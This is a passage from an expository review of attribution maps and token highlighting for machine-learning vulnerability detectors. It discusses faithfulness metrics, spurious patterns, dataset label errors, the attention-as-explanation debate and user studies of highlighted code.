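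The same caution applies to the finding that LineVul marked at least one comment line in 39% of the 937 functions. Comments don't affect how a program runs, so the colour is misplaced there. But the study doesn't report how many functions contain comments or how strong the marks were. If half of all lines had a positive total, a function with two comment lines would have at least one of them marked by chance 75% of the time.

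### Measuring overlap with graded colours

Counting a line as simply marked or unmarked throws away the difference between dark and pale. Pintore and colleagues, whose study appeared in a journal in 2026, keep it in a measure called Detection Alignment:

DA = Σ min(rₗ, gₗ) / Σ max(rₗ, gₗ)

rₗ is the relevance of line l on a scale from 0 to 1, and gₗ is 1 for a vulnerable line and 0 for any other. Both sums run over all lines of the function. If every relevance is 0 or 1, DA equals the overlap in the earlier table. Pintore and colleagues set DA to 0 for vulnerable functions that the detector misses.

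One study trained three models on each of three datasets and tested them on BigVul. It calculated relevance for each model in four ways: attention in the first layer, attention in the last layer, integrated gradients, and a method that passes the score backwards through the network. LineVul trained on PrimeVul, a more carefully cleaned dataset, failed to detect anything useful.

| Training data | Model | F1 | DA, lowest to highest |
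|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.094 to 0.124 |
| BigVul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.085 to 0.121 |
| BigVul | CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.078 to 0.122 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.101 to 0.118 |
| Devign | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.091 to 0.128 |
| Devign | CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.092 to 0.138 |
| PrimeVul | CodeBERT | 0.17 | 0.0001 or less |
| PrimeVul | CodeT5 | 0.29 | 0.005 to 0.011 |

Pintore and colleagues conclude that non-vulnerable lines drive most of the correct verdicts. The DA values are low, but a DA of 1 requires full relevance on every vulnerable line and none anywhere else. Suppose one line in 20 is vulnerable, and a map gives it a relevance of 1.0 and every other line 0.2. The darkest line is the vulnerable one, yet DA is only 1 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) = 0.21.

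The study has no random baseline, but a rough one can be calculated. According to Al Debeyan and colleagues, the median share of vulnerable lines in BigVul's vulnerable functions is 7%. If relevances were random and averaged 0.5, DA in a function with that share would be about 0.035 / (0.07 + 0.465) = 0.07. In a function where 20% of the lines are vulnerable, it would be about 0.17. The measured values of roughly 0.08 to 0.14 may therefore be little better than chance.

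The rows for Devign support this reading. About 5.6% of the test functions are vulnerable, so a detector that flagged every function would have an F1 score of 0.11. The models trained on Devign scored between 0.10 and 0.13, which means they could hardly tell vulnerable functions from clean ones. Yet their maps matched the vulnerable lines about as well as the maps of models with F1 scores above 0.9. The near-zero values for PrimeVul are probably due more to missed functions than to misplaced colour.

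DA also counts near misses as failures. In the paper's opening example, line 4 is vulnerable and the model relied on lines 3 and 5, but a reviewer who looked at those two lines would hardly overlook line 4.

### Why the colour goes astray

A misplaced colour can come from the attribution method or from the classifier itself. The choice of method matters, because different methods gave different results on libxml2 even though the verdict was the same each time. But even a perfect method would colour the wrong lines if the classifier had learned the wrong patterns.

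#### Patterns that happen to go with flaws

Classifiers learn whatever separates the vulnerable examples from the clean ones. Pintore and colleagues describe a function with a dangerous call to `strcpy`, which copies text without checking its length. CodeBERT flagged the function but gave more weight to a harmless `memcpy` a few lines below. In the training data, 766 of the 10,018 vulnerable functions contained `memcpy` and only 36 contained `strcpy`, so the model may have learned to associate `memcpy` with flaws. The counts don't prove this, because `memcpy` may be just as common in the clean functions, and the study doesn't give those figures.

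Cheng and colleagues tested more directly whether detectors had learned what makes code vulnerable. The standard fix in the 50-character example enlarges the block, but a programmer can also copy only 50 characters. They used such alternative fixes to repair 100 correctly flagged functions from each of six groups, using only tokens that already occurred in the data. The seven detectors classified 10% to 32% of these repaired functions correctly, and scored 55 to 87 percentage points higher on the standard fixes. They had evidently learned to recognise the usual repair and classified code without it as vulnerable.

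One of the two alternative repairs printed in the paper seems faulty. It shrinks the destination to 50 characters but leaves a later line that writes to position 99, so a detector would be right to still flag the function. Such errors would have to be very common to explain the whole drop.

Even arbitrary variable names can change a vulnerability detector's output. DeepWuKong replaces variable names with `VAR1`, `VAR2` and so on, and a data preparation error gave the same variable different numbers in the vulnerable and the fixed version. When Cheng and colleagues changed the numbering by hand, DeepWuKong misclassified both versions. In Marchetto's experiment, the keyword `public` and the opening bracket were each among VulDeePecker's ten most influential tokens in 99% of the Java functions.

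Cheng and colleagues also made 100 random changes to each flagged function, each altering one to three tokens or graph nodes. Of the changes that flipped the verdict, between 43% and 90%, depending on the detector, touched neither the triggering nor the fixing lines. These figures show that irrelevant code can flip a verdict, but not that it does so more often than expected by chance. If a tenth of the tokens lie on the triggering or fixing lines, a random change to three tokens misses those lines 0.9³ = 73% of the time.

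#### Input that the model never reads

Al Debeyan and colleagues examined the 118 vulnerable functions that LineVul missed and concluded that the main cause was its 512-token limit. They replaced CodeBERT with LongCoder, a language model for longer code, and raised the limit to 1,024 tokens. Recall rose from 88% to 93%, but they don't report whether the colour fell on more of the vulnerable lines.

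They also say that 69% of BigVul's vulnerable lines lie beyond the limit, which is hard to reconcile with the coverage of 62%. If the test set resembles the whole collection, LineVul could mark at most 31% of the test set's vulnerable lines. For coverage to reach 62% in the 937 correctly judged functions, the 118 missed functions would then have to contain at least half of all the vulnerable lines. It is more likely that lines were counted differently for the two figures.

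#### Labels that are wrong

Some of the apparent errors are mistakes in the dataset labels. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research that found wrong labels for 20% to 71% of the vulnerabilities in real-world datasets. Pintore and colleagues cite a finding that only 24% of the functions labelled vulnerable in Devign are actually vulnerable.

Many functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul differ from their patched versions only in their comments. Al Debeyan and colleagues removed all comments and dropped the functions that then matched their patched versions, which reduced the number of vulnerable functions by 29%, from 10,900 to 7,716. If line labels are taken from the changed lines, the lines labelled vulnerable in such a function are comments, and a map that colours one of them is counted as finding the flaw.

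### What better data changed

Al Debeyan and colleagues retrained LineVul without comments and without those functions. They also added the patched versions of vulnerable functions as clean examples, so that a risky-looking call alone would no longer identify a flaw. The F1 score rose from 92% to 96%, and coverage of vulnerable lines rose from 62% to 68%.

The improvement in F1 was statistically significant over ten runs, but cleaning also removed many mislabelled functions from the test data, so part of the gain may come from an easier test. The coverage figure still has no baseline. Taken at face value, it means a detector with an F1 score of 96% leaves about a third of the vulnerable lines unmarked. LongCoder did not improve the results further on the cleaned data.

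Cheng and colleagues changed the data more radically by retraining detectors on pairs of synthetic functions that differed almost only in the fixing lines, which a programmer would change to remove the flaw. For ReVeal, retraining raised the coverage of fixing lines by GradCAM's seven strongest nodes from 40% to 68%, but lowered their coverage of the triggering lines, where the flaw takes effect, from 61% to 40%. Reviewers who want to confirm an attack might therefore prefer the colouring from before retraining.

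These experiments suggest that an attribution map that colours comments, though a nuisance to a reviewer, gives the detector's developer a reason to inspect the training data. LineVul's F1 score of 92% did not reveal that nearly a third of the vulnerable functions in BigVul differed from their patched versions only in comments. Al Debeyan and colleagues argue that maps are valuable for finding such problems, and their cleaned dataset is good evidence for this.

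Developers can also tolerate more noise than reviewers. They can look for patterns across 937 functions, where occasional errors by the attribution method matter less, while a reviewer depends on the map of a single function. But a developer may try to fix a pattern that comes from the attribution method rather than the classifier. Al Debeyan and colleagues warn that another method might have led them to different conclusions. They tried two others, but on LineVul both produced only positive contributions, so neither could show which tokens had lowered the score. A developer who suspects that comments influence the verdicts should therefore delete the comments and run the same classifier again before changing the training data.

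## What the map shows of the model's reasoning

If a map colours `shell=True` in the thumbnail function, a reviewer could conclude that the model rated this code as suspicious, that the model's score depended on this token, or that the model flagged it for a particular reason, such as that a visitor's text can reach the shell. A confidence map supports only the first conclusion, and a faithful attribution map supports the second. Neither can show the reason, because a map has one number per token and a reason is a rule about how pieces of code relate.

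### Two classifiers with the same map

Imagine a version of the thumbnail function that reads the file name straight from the web request, so that the token `request` marks the text as user-controlled. Two invented classifiers score it with `request` and `shell=True` masked or present:

| `request` | `shell=True` | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| masked | masked | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| present | masked | 0.1 | 0.5 |
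| masked | present | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| present | present | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Classifier A reacts only to the combination, which is close to the real rule for command injection. Classifier B adds 0.4 for each piece, whatever else the function contains.

For classifier A, the first piece revealed in the Shapley calculation adds nothing and the second adds 0.8, so each piece averages 0.4 over the two orders. For classifier B, each piece adds 0.4 in either order. Integrated gradients also assign 0.4 to each piece in both classifiers. The two classifiers therefore have identical attribution maps, and a confidence map would show 0.9 for both.

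The difference between A and B matters when the code changes. A nightly job that runs a fixed command with `shell=True` scores 0.1 with A and 0.5 with B. A function that takes a name from the request but passes it on safely as a list gets the same scores. At a threshold of 0.4, B raises a false alarm on both, and reviewers can't predict this from B's map of the vulnerable function.

Masking one piece at a time does tell the classifiers apart here, with contributions of 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B. A developer who has all four scores can also calculate the interaction between the two pieces:

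interaction = F(both) − F(`request` only) − F(`shell=True` only) + F(neither)

This gives 0.8 for A and 0 for B, which a display could show by drawing a line between the two pieces. But a function of 500 tokens has 124,750 pairs, and many rules involve more than two tokens. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues for assigning contributions to groups instead. It proves that attribution to single features fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attribution to groups can succeed. In code, `shell`, `=` and `True` form an obvious group, but a related token such as `request` may be many lines away.

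Classifier A could show an interaction of 0.8 because it has learned that user-controlled text can reach the shell, or because it has learned only that the two pieces often occur together in vulnerable training examples. To find out which, a developer would have to test it on functions that contain both pieces but never pass the request's text to the shell.

### What the impossibility results rule out

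The problem extends beyond small examples. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the contributions sum to the change in score. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate effects, each input gets the contribution it would get alone. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

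For any such attribution method, and any two ways a model's score might respond to a small change in an input, there are two models that respond in these different ways but for which the method gives that input the same contribution. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell which model produced it. The paper defines sensitivity as the chance of recognising a model that depends on the input, and specificity as the chance of recognising one that doesn't. Their guaranteed values can't add up to more than 1, a total that tossing a coin also achieves.

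A simplified case in C shows how this happens. Suppose the score depends on a single token, the name of the function that copies a string:

| Function name | Classifier C | Classifier D |
|---|---|---|
| padding (the baseline) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| `strcpy` | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| `strncpy` | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Completeness requires `strcpy` to have a contribution of 0.8 in both cases. But replacing it with `strncpy`, which limits the length of the copy, clears the function with C and makes no difference with D. The attribution compares the code with padding, but the programmer wants to compare it with other code.

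These theorems concern the worst case, and a proof that misleading models exist doesn't show that training produces them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight ordinary datasets. They used the attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, and integrated gradients both performed close to guessing. Plain gradients and two other local methods did better on some simple tabular datasets, but no method did on images. None of the datasets contained code, so the size of the problem for vulnerability detectors is unknown.

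Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing an exact question and then querying the model repeatedly to answer it. If a programmer wants to know whether `strncpy` would lower the score, the tool can substitute it and run the classifier again. For a question this narrow, one extra run is more informative than any attribution map.

### Reasons that have no token

Some reasons can't be coloured at all. Consider two lines of C:

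```c
free(p);
log_size(p->size);
```

If one line of code frees memory and the next line reads it, the code has a bug that would disappear if the two lines were swapped. A map can darken both lines, but it can't show that their order is the problem. Similarly, `strncpy(buf, name, MAX_LEN)` is safe only if `MAX_LEN` is no larger than the buffer, and its value may be set in another file. The map also can't highlight a missing check, because there is no token to darken.

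Masking can't reveal a missing check either, because it only removes code. A tool would have to add the check and test whether the score falls. This is a counterfactual explanation, which shows a change that would reverse the verdict. *A user-centred evaluation of DisCERN* (Wijekoon and Wiratunga, 2023) describes a tool that produces such explanations. It finds the most similar function that the classifier labels clean, uses an attribution method to find the most influential tokens in the flagged function, and replaces statements around them with statements from the clean one until the verdict changes. This is closer to what a programmer needs, but the change may reverse the verdict without removing the flaw.

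A good score is also little evidence of how a classifier reasons. The classifier behind DisCERN is a random forest that uses only how often each token occurs, not the order, and it reached an F1 score of 0.976 on synthetic Java functions. A classifier of this design gives both versions of the `free` example the same score. Even if a map of its verdict coloured `free`, the reason could not be that the program uses the memory after freeing it.

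In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) gave Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, 472 C and C++ functions, half of them vulnerable. They compared how its attention heads, the units that each produce one table of attention weights, behaved on safe and vulnerable functions. The five heads that differed most between the two groups all focused more sharply on safe functions. The researchers conclude that the model mainly recognises safe patterns, such as bounds checks, and flags code that lacks them. The top-ranked head's attention was weak and spread out on vulnerable functions, so a map based on it would highlight almost nothing in them.

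Their own interventions fit this account poorly. Disabling a head that recognises safe code should make the model flag more safe functions. When they disabled one of the five heads, the model still cleared 95% of the safe functions that it had classified correctly before, but it caught only 62% of the vulnerable ones, so that head evidently helps to detect flaws. Disabling 20 units that were more active on vulnerable code had a similar effect: the model cleared 94% of the safe functions and caught 51% of the vulnerable ones. Al Atiiq and colleagues may be right about part of the mechanism, but the model also appears to use signs that a flaw is present. Larger models or models trained for this task may work differently.

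### Deleting the coloured tokens

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for calling an attribution faithful. It must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens to the output when someone alters the input, and the model's training must have covered inputs altered in that way. The most common test checks only whether the prediction is right. It removes the top-ranked tokens and measures the fall in the score, in one of two forms:

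comprehensiveness = F(all tokens) − F(all tokens except the top-ranked ones)

sufficiency = F(all tokens) − F(only the top-ranked tokens)

A good map has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. In the earlier masking example, the thumbnail function's score fell from 0.91 to 0.11 when `True` and `filename` were masked, so the comprehensiveness of those two tokens is 0.80. If the function scored 0.71 with only those two tokens, their sufficiency would be 0.20.

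The unnatural input that masking creates is a bigger problem here, because keeping 5% of a 200-token function leaves ten tokens among 190 blanks. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect on images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.7% of photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A new network trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.5%, so most of the useful information remained, and the original network had failed mainly because it had never processed such pictures. A large fall after deletion therefore means little unless it is clearly larger than the fall after deleting random tokens.

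Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the network after every deletion. In this test, plain gradients and integrated gradients ranked pixels no better than chance. But retraining tests a different model from the one the map describes. If a function contains two signs of the same flaw and the test deletes the one the original classifier relied on, the new classifier can learn to use the other, which makes the deleted token look unimportant. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that the test persistently favours blurry maps, so it is poorly suited to a display that should point to single tokens.

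Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue instead that for a given trained model, the score clearly fell because the tokens were removed. But a model that has never processed blanks responds to them in ways that depend partly on its random starting weights, which people don't expect a map to reflect. They therefore added a copy of each training text with 50% to 95% of its tokens blanked out. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points on six text datasets. Training on blanked copies has a drawback for code, because a function would keep the label "vulnerable" even when the blanks hide the flaw.

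They also compared attribution methods with a random search that tries many sets of tokens and keeps the best. With equal computing time, only their own search method consistently beat the random search, and integrated gradients was among the methods that did not.

Code allows a more natural test than blanking. A developer can rename a variable, change `True` to `False` or swap two independent lines, and the result is still a program that someone might have written. If the map gives a variable's name a large contribution, renaming the variable should change the score.

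*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) instead inserts an irrelevant feature into the input and checks that the attribution method, FeatureSHAP, assigns it a contribution of zero. With four language models that wrote or summarised code, the median contribution was zero. This result is reassuring, but the test is modest, and a contribution of zero would be wrong if the feature did affect a model's output.

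Passing a deletion test is also weak evidence that the map highlights the flaw. Cheng and colleagues report a case in which deletion-test scores stayed between 74% and 92% while coverage of the lines that trigger the flaw ranged from 7% to 64%.

### Randomising the model

A map can look sensible even when it doesn't depend on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this by replacing an image network's learned weights with random ones and calculating the maps again. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. If a method explains what a network has learned, its maps in both cases should differ clearly from those for the normally trained network.

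Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same map with random weights as with trained ones. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without a trained model. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after randomisation, although the signs of the contributions were soon unrelated to the original ones. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a real explanation.

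A rule that colours every function call would be the code equivalent of an edge detector. It would highlight `subprocess.run` and `memcpy`, and many reviewers would find the result convincing. A buyer can ask a vendor to run the display on an untrained copy of the network and compare that map with the trained network's map.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the pictures. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, a good method may highlight the digit for both a trained and an untrained network, because there is nothing else to highlight. They therefore built pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the answer, such as an espresso beside a baboon. Guided backpropagation passed the check on this picture, highlighting only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for the untrained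 one.

Yona and Greenfeld agree that a map should depend on the model, but they worry that a carefully designed check may be so easy to pass that it can't show which method is better. For code, the test functions should contain several suspicious calls, only one of them dangerous, because every method will probably colour the call if there is only one.

### The dispute over attention

LineVul's colours come from attention weights, and researchers have argued since 2019 about whether such weights explain a model's prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, give two arguments that they don't. First, attention in their LSTM classifiers agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's influence. On film reviews, its rank correlation was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with the effect of removing each word, where 1 would mean the same order of words and 0 no relation.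 Second, they found very different attention weights that gave the same prediction. In one negative review, they could move the attention from "waste" to "was" and the output stayed at 0.01. They argue that highlighting "waste" as the reason is misleading, because either word could get the credit.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) reply in *Attention is not not Explanation* that nobody can choose attention weights freely. The network calculates them with parts trained together with the rest of the model, so changing them by hand for one review doesn't show that a real model would behave that way. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to make the same predictions with different attention. This worked for some datasets, but the weights differed less than in the manual experiment.

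Next they gave the weights to a much simpler network that processed each word without its context. On film reviews, this network reached an F1 score of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights for all words, and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to produce different ones. The original weights evidently contained information about which words mattered. They think attention provides one of several possible explanations, and that the existence of others doesn't make it false.

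Part of the disagreement is about what "explanation" means. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model produced its output. They accept the weak correlations and concede that the alternative weights are a problem for anyone who wants a single true explanation. Jain and Wallace therefore have the stronger case for a reviewer who wants to know whether the score depended on a token.

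*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks in its subtitle why anyone should use attention to explain a model's output when other attribution methods exist. It also points out that most of the debate concerned LSTMs with a single attention mechanism. LineVul, a transformer, has 144 attention tables. There is some reason to expect attention and gradients to correlate less in a transformer. The correlation was about 0.65 on film reviews in Jain and Wallace's simplest networks, where each position holds information about its own word only. An LSTM mixes in information from neighbouring words, and a transformer mixes at every layer.

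Developers can use the reply's method of retraining a model with all attention weights equal and comparing its performance with the original's. On two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01, so the attention weights there could explain very little. *The elephant in the interpretability room* also describes a way to train models that give certain words little attention while still relying on them. A model may therefore rely on a variable name even if the name is pale on an attention map.

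Comparing methods, as Jain and Wallace did, also has limits. Two methods may disagree because they measure different things, as masking and Shapley values do. They may also agree and both miss what matters, as Shapley values and integrated gradients did for classifiers A and B.

### When a pointer is enough

A reviewer might argue that if the colour leads to the flaw, anyone who can read the code can work out the attack without knowing how the classifier found it. Ganz and colleagues take roughly this position. They treat maps as pointers to interesting code, and consider a map's connection to the real flaw more important than criteria such as deletion tests. In their libxml2 example, GNNExplainer came close to the crash even though it had the worst results on such criteria. Wijekoon and Wiratunga likewise expect highlighting to be enough for experts, who know how to correct the flaw themselves.

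This is a good defence of a map that only shows people where to start reading. Such a map should be judged by its location accuracy, and its faithfulness matters mainly to the developer.

The defence fails once a reviewer uses the colour to dismiss an alert. In the `strcpy` example from Pintore and colleagues, most of the darkest lines come just after the flaw, and one of them contains the harmless `memcpy` call. A reviewer who uses the map as a guide to where to look will read the neighbouring lines and probably find the flaw. But if they take the dark lines as the model's reason for the alert, they may check `memcpy`, find it safe and close a correct alert.

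If a programmer edits a coloured line and the colour disappears, that doesn't prove the flaw is fixed, because the score depended on that line but the flaw may not have. The classifier's good record on familiar projects carries over to a new one only if whatever it relied on still occurs alongside flaws there. Even a map that highlights the right lines can't show whether it does.

### Reasons in writing

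A written explanation can describe an order of events, a missing check or a path through several files. Language models can now do this well. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports an audit of 420 explanations of 30 functions, half by GPT-5.4 and half by the smaller DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B. One reviewer rated 205 of GPT-5.4's 210 explanations as fully correct, and the other rated 209 as fully correct. For the DeepSeek model, the figures were 122 and 138 of 210.

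The reviewers judged whether the text was right about the code. A text can meet that standard and still be wrong about why a detector flagged the code, especially if a different model wrote the text. For example, the detector might have reacted to a variable called `cmd`, while the text correctly explains a command injection attack. That explanation is more useful for fixing the program than knowing what triggered the alert. But it may mislead someone deciding whether to trust the detector's next alert, because it suggests that the detector recognized the vulnerability when it may have flagged the right code by luck.

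Even when the same model gives the verdict and the explanation, it can produce a plausible justification for a verdict it reached in another way. Wiegreffe and Pinter cite a comparison with people, who often give believable reasons for their actions that aren't the real ones. They also cite research in which explanations written after the fact increased users' trust. The entry "Why Claude believes it" in a Claude Security finding is therefore best read as an argument about the code, which the reviewer can check, rather than as a record of how the model reached the finding.

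Unlike a colour, a written reason does make a claim specific enough to test. Suppose the reason given for flagging a function as vulnerable is that text from the request reaches a shell. A developer can replace the request with a fixed file name and run the detector again. Classifier A's score drops from 0.9 to 0.1, as the stated reason implies. Classifier B's score drops only to 0.5, so `shell=True` raises it even without user input. A detector whose score stays at 0.9 must have flagged the function for some other reason. The developer should also make a change that is irrelevant to the stated reason, such as renaming `cmd`, and check that the score does not change.

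## Experiments with programmers and security practitioners

Even well-calibrated highlighting that marks the right lines is useful only if it helps people review code better, and few researchers have tested whether it does. The study closest to security review used marked lines instead of shaded tokens. In the most detailed study of shaded tokens, programmers tried to repair faulty code, but the task did not involve security. Other experiments tested whole tools in which highlighting was one of several features.

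### Marked lines and written explanations

In *How vulnerability explanations help software practitioners confirm and fix code vulnerabilities*, Al Debeyan, Hall and colleagues (2026) gave 99 software practitioners a series of exercises in which they had to confirm that code labelled as vulnerable really was, and fix it. The explanations came in four forms: the vulnerable lines, the type of vulnerability, a short text and a long text. For the thumbnail function, these might be a mark on the `subprocess` line, the words "command injection", a one-sentence explanation that a visitor's file name reaches the shell, and several paragraphs on the attack and how to fix the code.

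Participants did better at both tasks with any of the four forms. This is the most direct evidence that pointing to lines helps people deal with security flaws. Participants performed best with the short text, although they said they preferred the long one. The doctoral thesis *Towards robust software vulnerability detection* (Debeyan and Hall, 2025) describes a survey of 99 practitioners with four types of explanation. It also reports that short text was the most effective, but that practitioners preferred it too. The two studies differ only on preference, which matters less than performance when choosing a display.

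How far the result applies to a confidence map depends on where the marked lines came from. The article's abstract calls them "vulnerable lines", which suggests they were marked correctly, but it doesn't specify whether they came from known fixes or from a detector. It also gives no separate figures for each form.

The difference could be large. Suppose reviewers find 40% of flaws unaided, 70% if a map marks the right line and 30% if it marks a wrong one. With a map that is right for a share q of the flaws, they find

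0.70q + 0.30(1 − q) = 0.30 + 0.40q

In a hypothetical example, a map that is right 60% of the time raises the result to 54%, and one that is right 20% of the time lowers it to 38%. A map in this example must be right more than 25% of the time to help. LineVul ranked a vulnerable line first in only 4% of functions from unfamiliar projects, so an experiment that highlighted the correct lines would be weak evidence for how well a display that marked LineVul's first choice would work.

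A higher confirmation rate could also mean that an explanation made people more trusting without improving their judgement, because someone who believes every label will confirm every real flaw. Distinguishing these effects requires exercises that include false alarms. Trust less plausibly accounts for the better fixes, because a correct repair takes some understanding of the flaw.

The participants were willing to give up a little precision and recall for richer explanations, and what they wanted depended on the stage of development at which the tool runs. That is plausible, since an editor extension interrupts someone who is writing the code, while a scan before release produces a list for someone who may never have read the code. Al Debeyan and colleagues found no existing tool that explained its alerts in text, but the products from OpenAI and Anthropic described in the first section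 now do so.

### Shaded tokens in a repair task

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues ran the main experiment on coloured tokens, reported in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023). Their 30 participants all worked for one large American technology company, and half had used Python for more than five years.

The tasks were three easy problems from LeetCode, a practice site for programmers. Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, had produced a faulty solution to each in June 2022. One solution was full of Ruby syntax, although the task called for Python, another added an extra 0 to every result, and the third had two small mistakes. Each programmer corrected all three, with a different display for each, and had up to 10 minutes per problem. The pairing of displays with problems was random. The programmers could run automatic tests at any time.

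One display had no highlights, and another coloured tokens with a generation probability below 0.694. The third coloured tokens that people were likely to edit. Nine other programmers had already corrected the same code, six on each problem, and this display coloured every token that at least four of the six had changed, deleted or commented out.

The edit display was therefore close to an answer key. No such key exists for new code, so the experiment shows what good highlights could do, but not whether a trained model could produce them.

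Vasconcelos and colleagues chose 0.694 so that both displays coloured about the same amount, 205 characters for generation probability and 203 for predicted edits. The comparison is therefore a fair test of where the colour falls, though most of the edit display's colour was in the solution with the Ruby syntax. In the solution with the extra 0, the edit display coloured only that 0, and deleting it was enough to pass every test. The generation probability display coloured correct code in that solution, such as `class`, `if` and `return`.

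| Measure | No highlights | Generation probability | Predicted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time in minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Attempts that ran into the time limit | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Coloured tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Uncoloured tokens left unchanged | 79.3% | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Usefulness of the highlights, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |
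| Participants who ranked this tool first | 9 | 8 | 13 |

#### Time and correctness

Programmers were faster with highlights based on predicted edits than with highlights based on generation probability (p = 0.003). The advantage over no highlights is less certain (p = 0.066). If the highlights had no effect, about 7% of such experiments would still show a difference at least this large.

The 10-minute limit probably made these averages closer than they would otherwise have been. Without highlights, 70% of the attempts reached the limit, so the other 30% must have taken (9.28 − 0.70 × 10) / 0.30 = 7.6 minutes on average. With predicted edits, 44% reached it and the rest took (8.61 − 0.44 × 10) / 0.56 = 7.5 minutes on average. Attempts that finished took about equally long with either display, but 56% finished with predicted edits and only 30% without highlights.

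The differences in tests passed were not significant (p = 0.145), although on all three problems programmers passed the most tests with predicted edits highlighted and the fewest with generation probability. Lack of time explains most of the low scores. On two of the problems, everyone who finished passed every test. On the solution with the Ruby syntax, those who finished without highlights also passed every test, while those who finished with predicted edits averaged 50% and those with generation probability 33%. These two averages come from only a handful of people and could be chance, or some programmers may have submitted their code once they had dealt with the highlighted parts.

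#### Whether the colour changed what people did

People edited most of the tokens that the edit display coloured, but many of those tokens were wrong and likely to be edited anyway. Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore compared how often the same tokens survived with and without colour. Without colour, 53.5% survived, compared with 35.3% with it, so the colour itself accounts for a drop of about 18 percentage points. For tokens selected by generation probability, the figures were 76.8% without colour and 73.9% with it, a drop of about three points.

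Programmers evidently ignored colour that made no sense to them. One called it "noise", and another noticed that it marked code the model had got right. This is reassuring about obviously useless highlights, but a vulnerability map can make a more dangerous error by colouring harmless code that looks risky, as CodeBERT's did with a `memcpy` call. Neither display was designed to test how people respond to this kind of error.

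#### From repair to security review

Unlike most code in a security review, every solution in the experiment contained an error. The programmers could also run tests to check their repairs, whereas an insecure function can pass all its tests. Finding the flaw was probably a smaller part of the job than in a security review, because the solutions were short, the problems were easy, and running the code could expose the mistakes.

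Edit predictions have a further weakness for security. As Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge, they depend on people noticing what is wrong, so a mistake that everyone overlooks stays uncoloured. For example, `make_thumbnail` produces good thumbnails, so six programmers checking whether it works would probably leave `shell=True` alone, and a display trained on their edits would leave it uncoloured. Training data for a security display would have to come from people who were looking for ways to attack the code.

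Experience made a bigger difference than any display. Averaged over all three displays, participants with less than a year of Python passed 8.3% of the tests, and those with more than five years passed 51.5%. Everybody used every display, so these differences largely cancel out when the displays are compared. In an experiment with a separate group for each display, a few extra experienced people in one group could easily hide an effect of the highlights or create the appearance of one.

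### Displays that programmers preferred

After the tasks, Vasconcelos and colleagues showed the participants sketches of other displays. Participants disliked a single score for the whole solution because it didn't help them find the error. One programmer expected to discard and rewrite low-scoring code. Token highlights were more popular, but several people worried about having too many, and one didn't want "a sea of color". Some suggested marking a line, or a block that does one specific task, and DeepVulGuard's users wanted something similar.

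Several participants liked having multiple levels of shading because it would help them decide where to start in a long piece of code. One of them planned to begin with the fainter highlights, which would be the wrong place to start if darker means more doubtful, so even a simple scale needs a legend.

Hardly any participants wanted exact numbers. In the sketch, a percentage appeared when the pointer rested on a token, and one programmer called this "horrible" because nobody has time to work out what such figures mean while coding. This suggests that marks in the margin would suit readers who can't distinguish the shades better than pop-up scores would. A security reviewer who spends an hour on one file may have more patience for figures than a programmer accepting a suggestion, but the study didn't include that situation.

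The participants also rejected two interactive features. They saw little use in a menu of alternative tokens, since correcting one token by hand is quick, and they found highlights that changed during editing disruptive. They preferred to press a button to update them. Several asked for a slider or a few settings to control how much code the tool highlights. On a vulnerability map, such a slider would let reviewers choose the balance between precision and recall.

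Many participants wanted to know why the tool had coloured a token. One said the colour alone didn't show whether to delete the word, add to it or distrust the whole line. This helps explain why even the near-perfect edit highlights got an average rating of only 3.92 out of 7, which is roughly neutral. Others noticed that colour can't mark a missing case. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest marking these with a sign in the margin, like the breakpoints programmers set when debugging.

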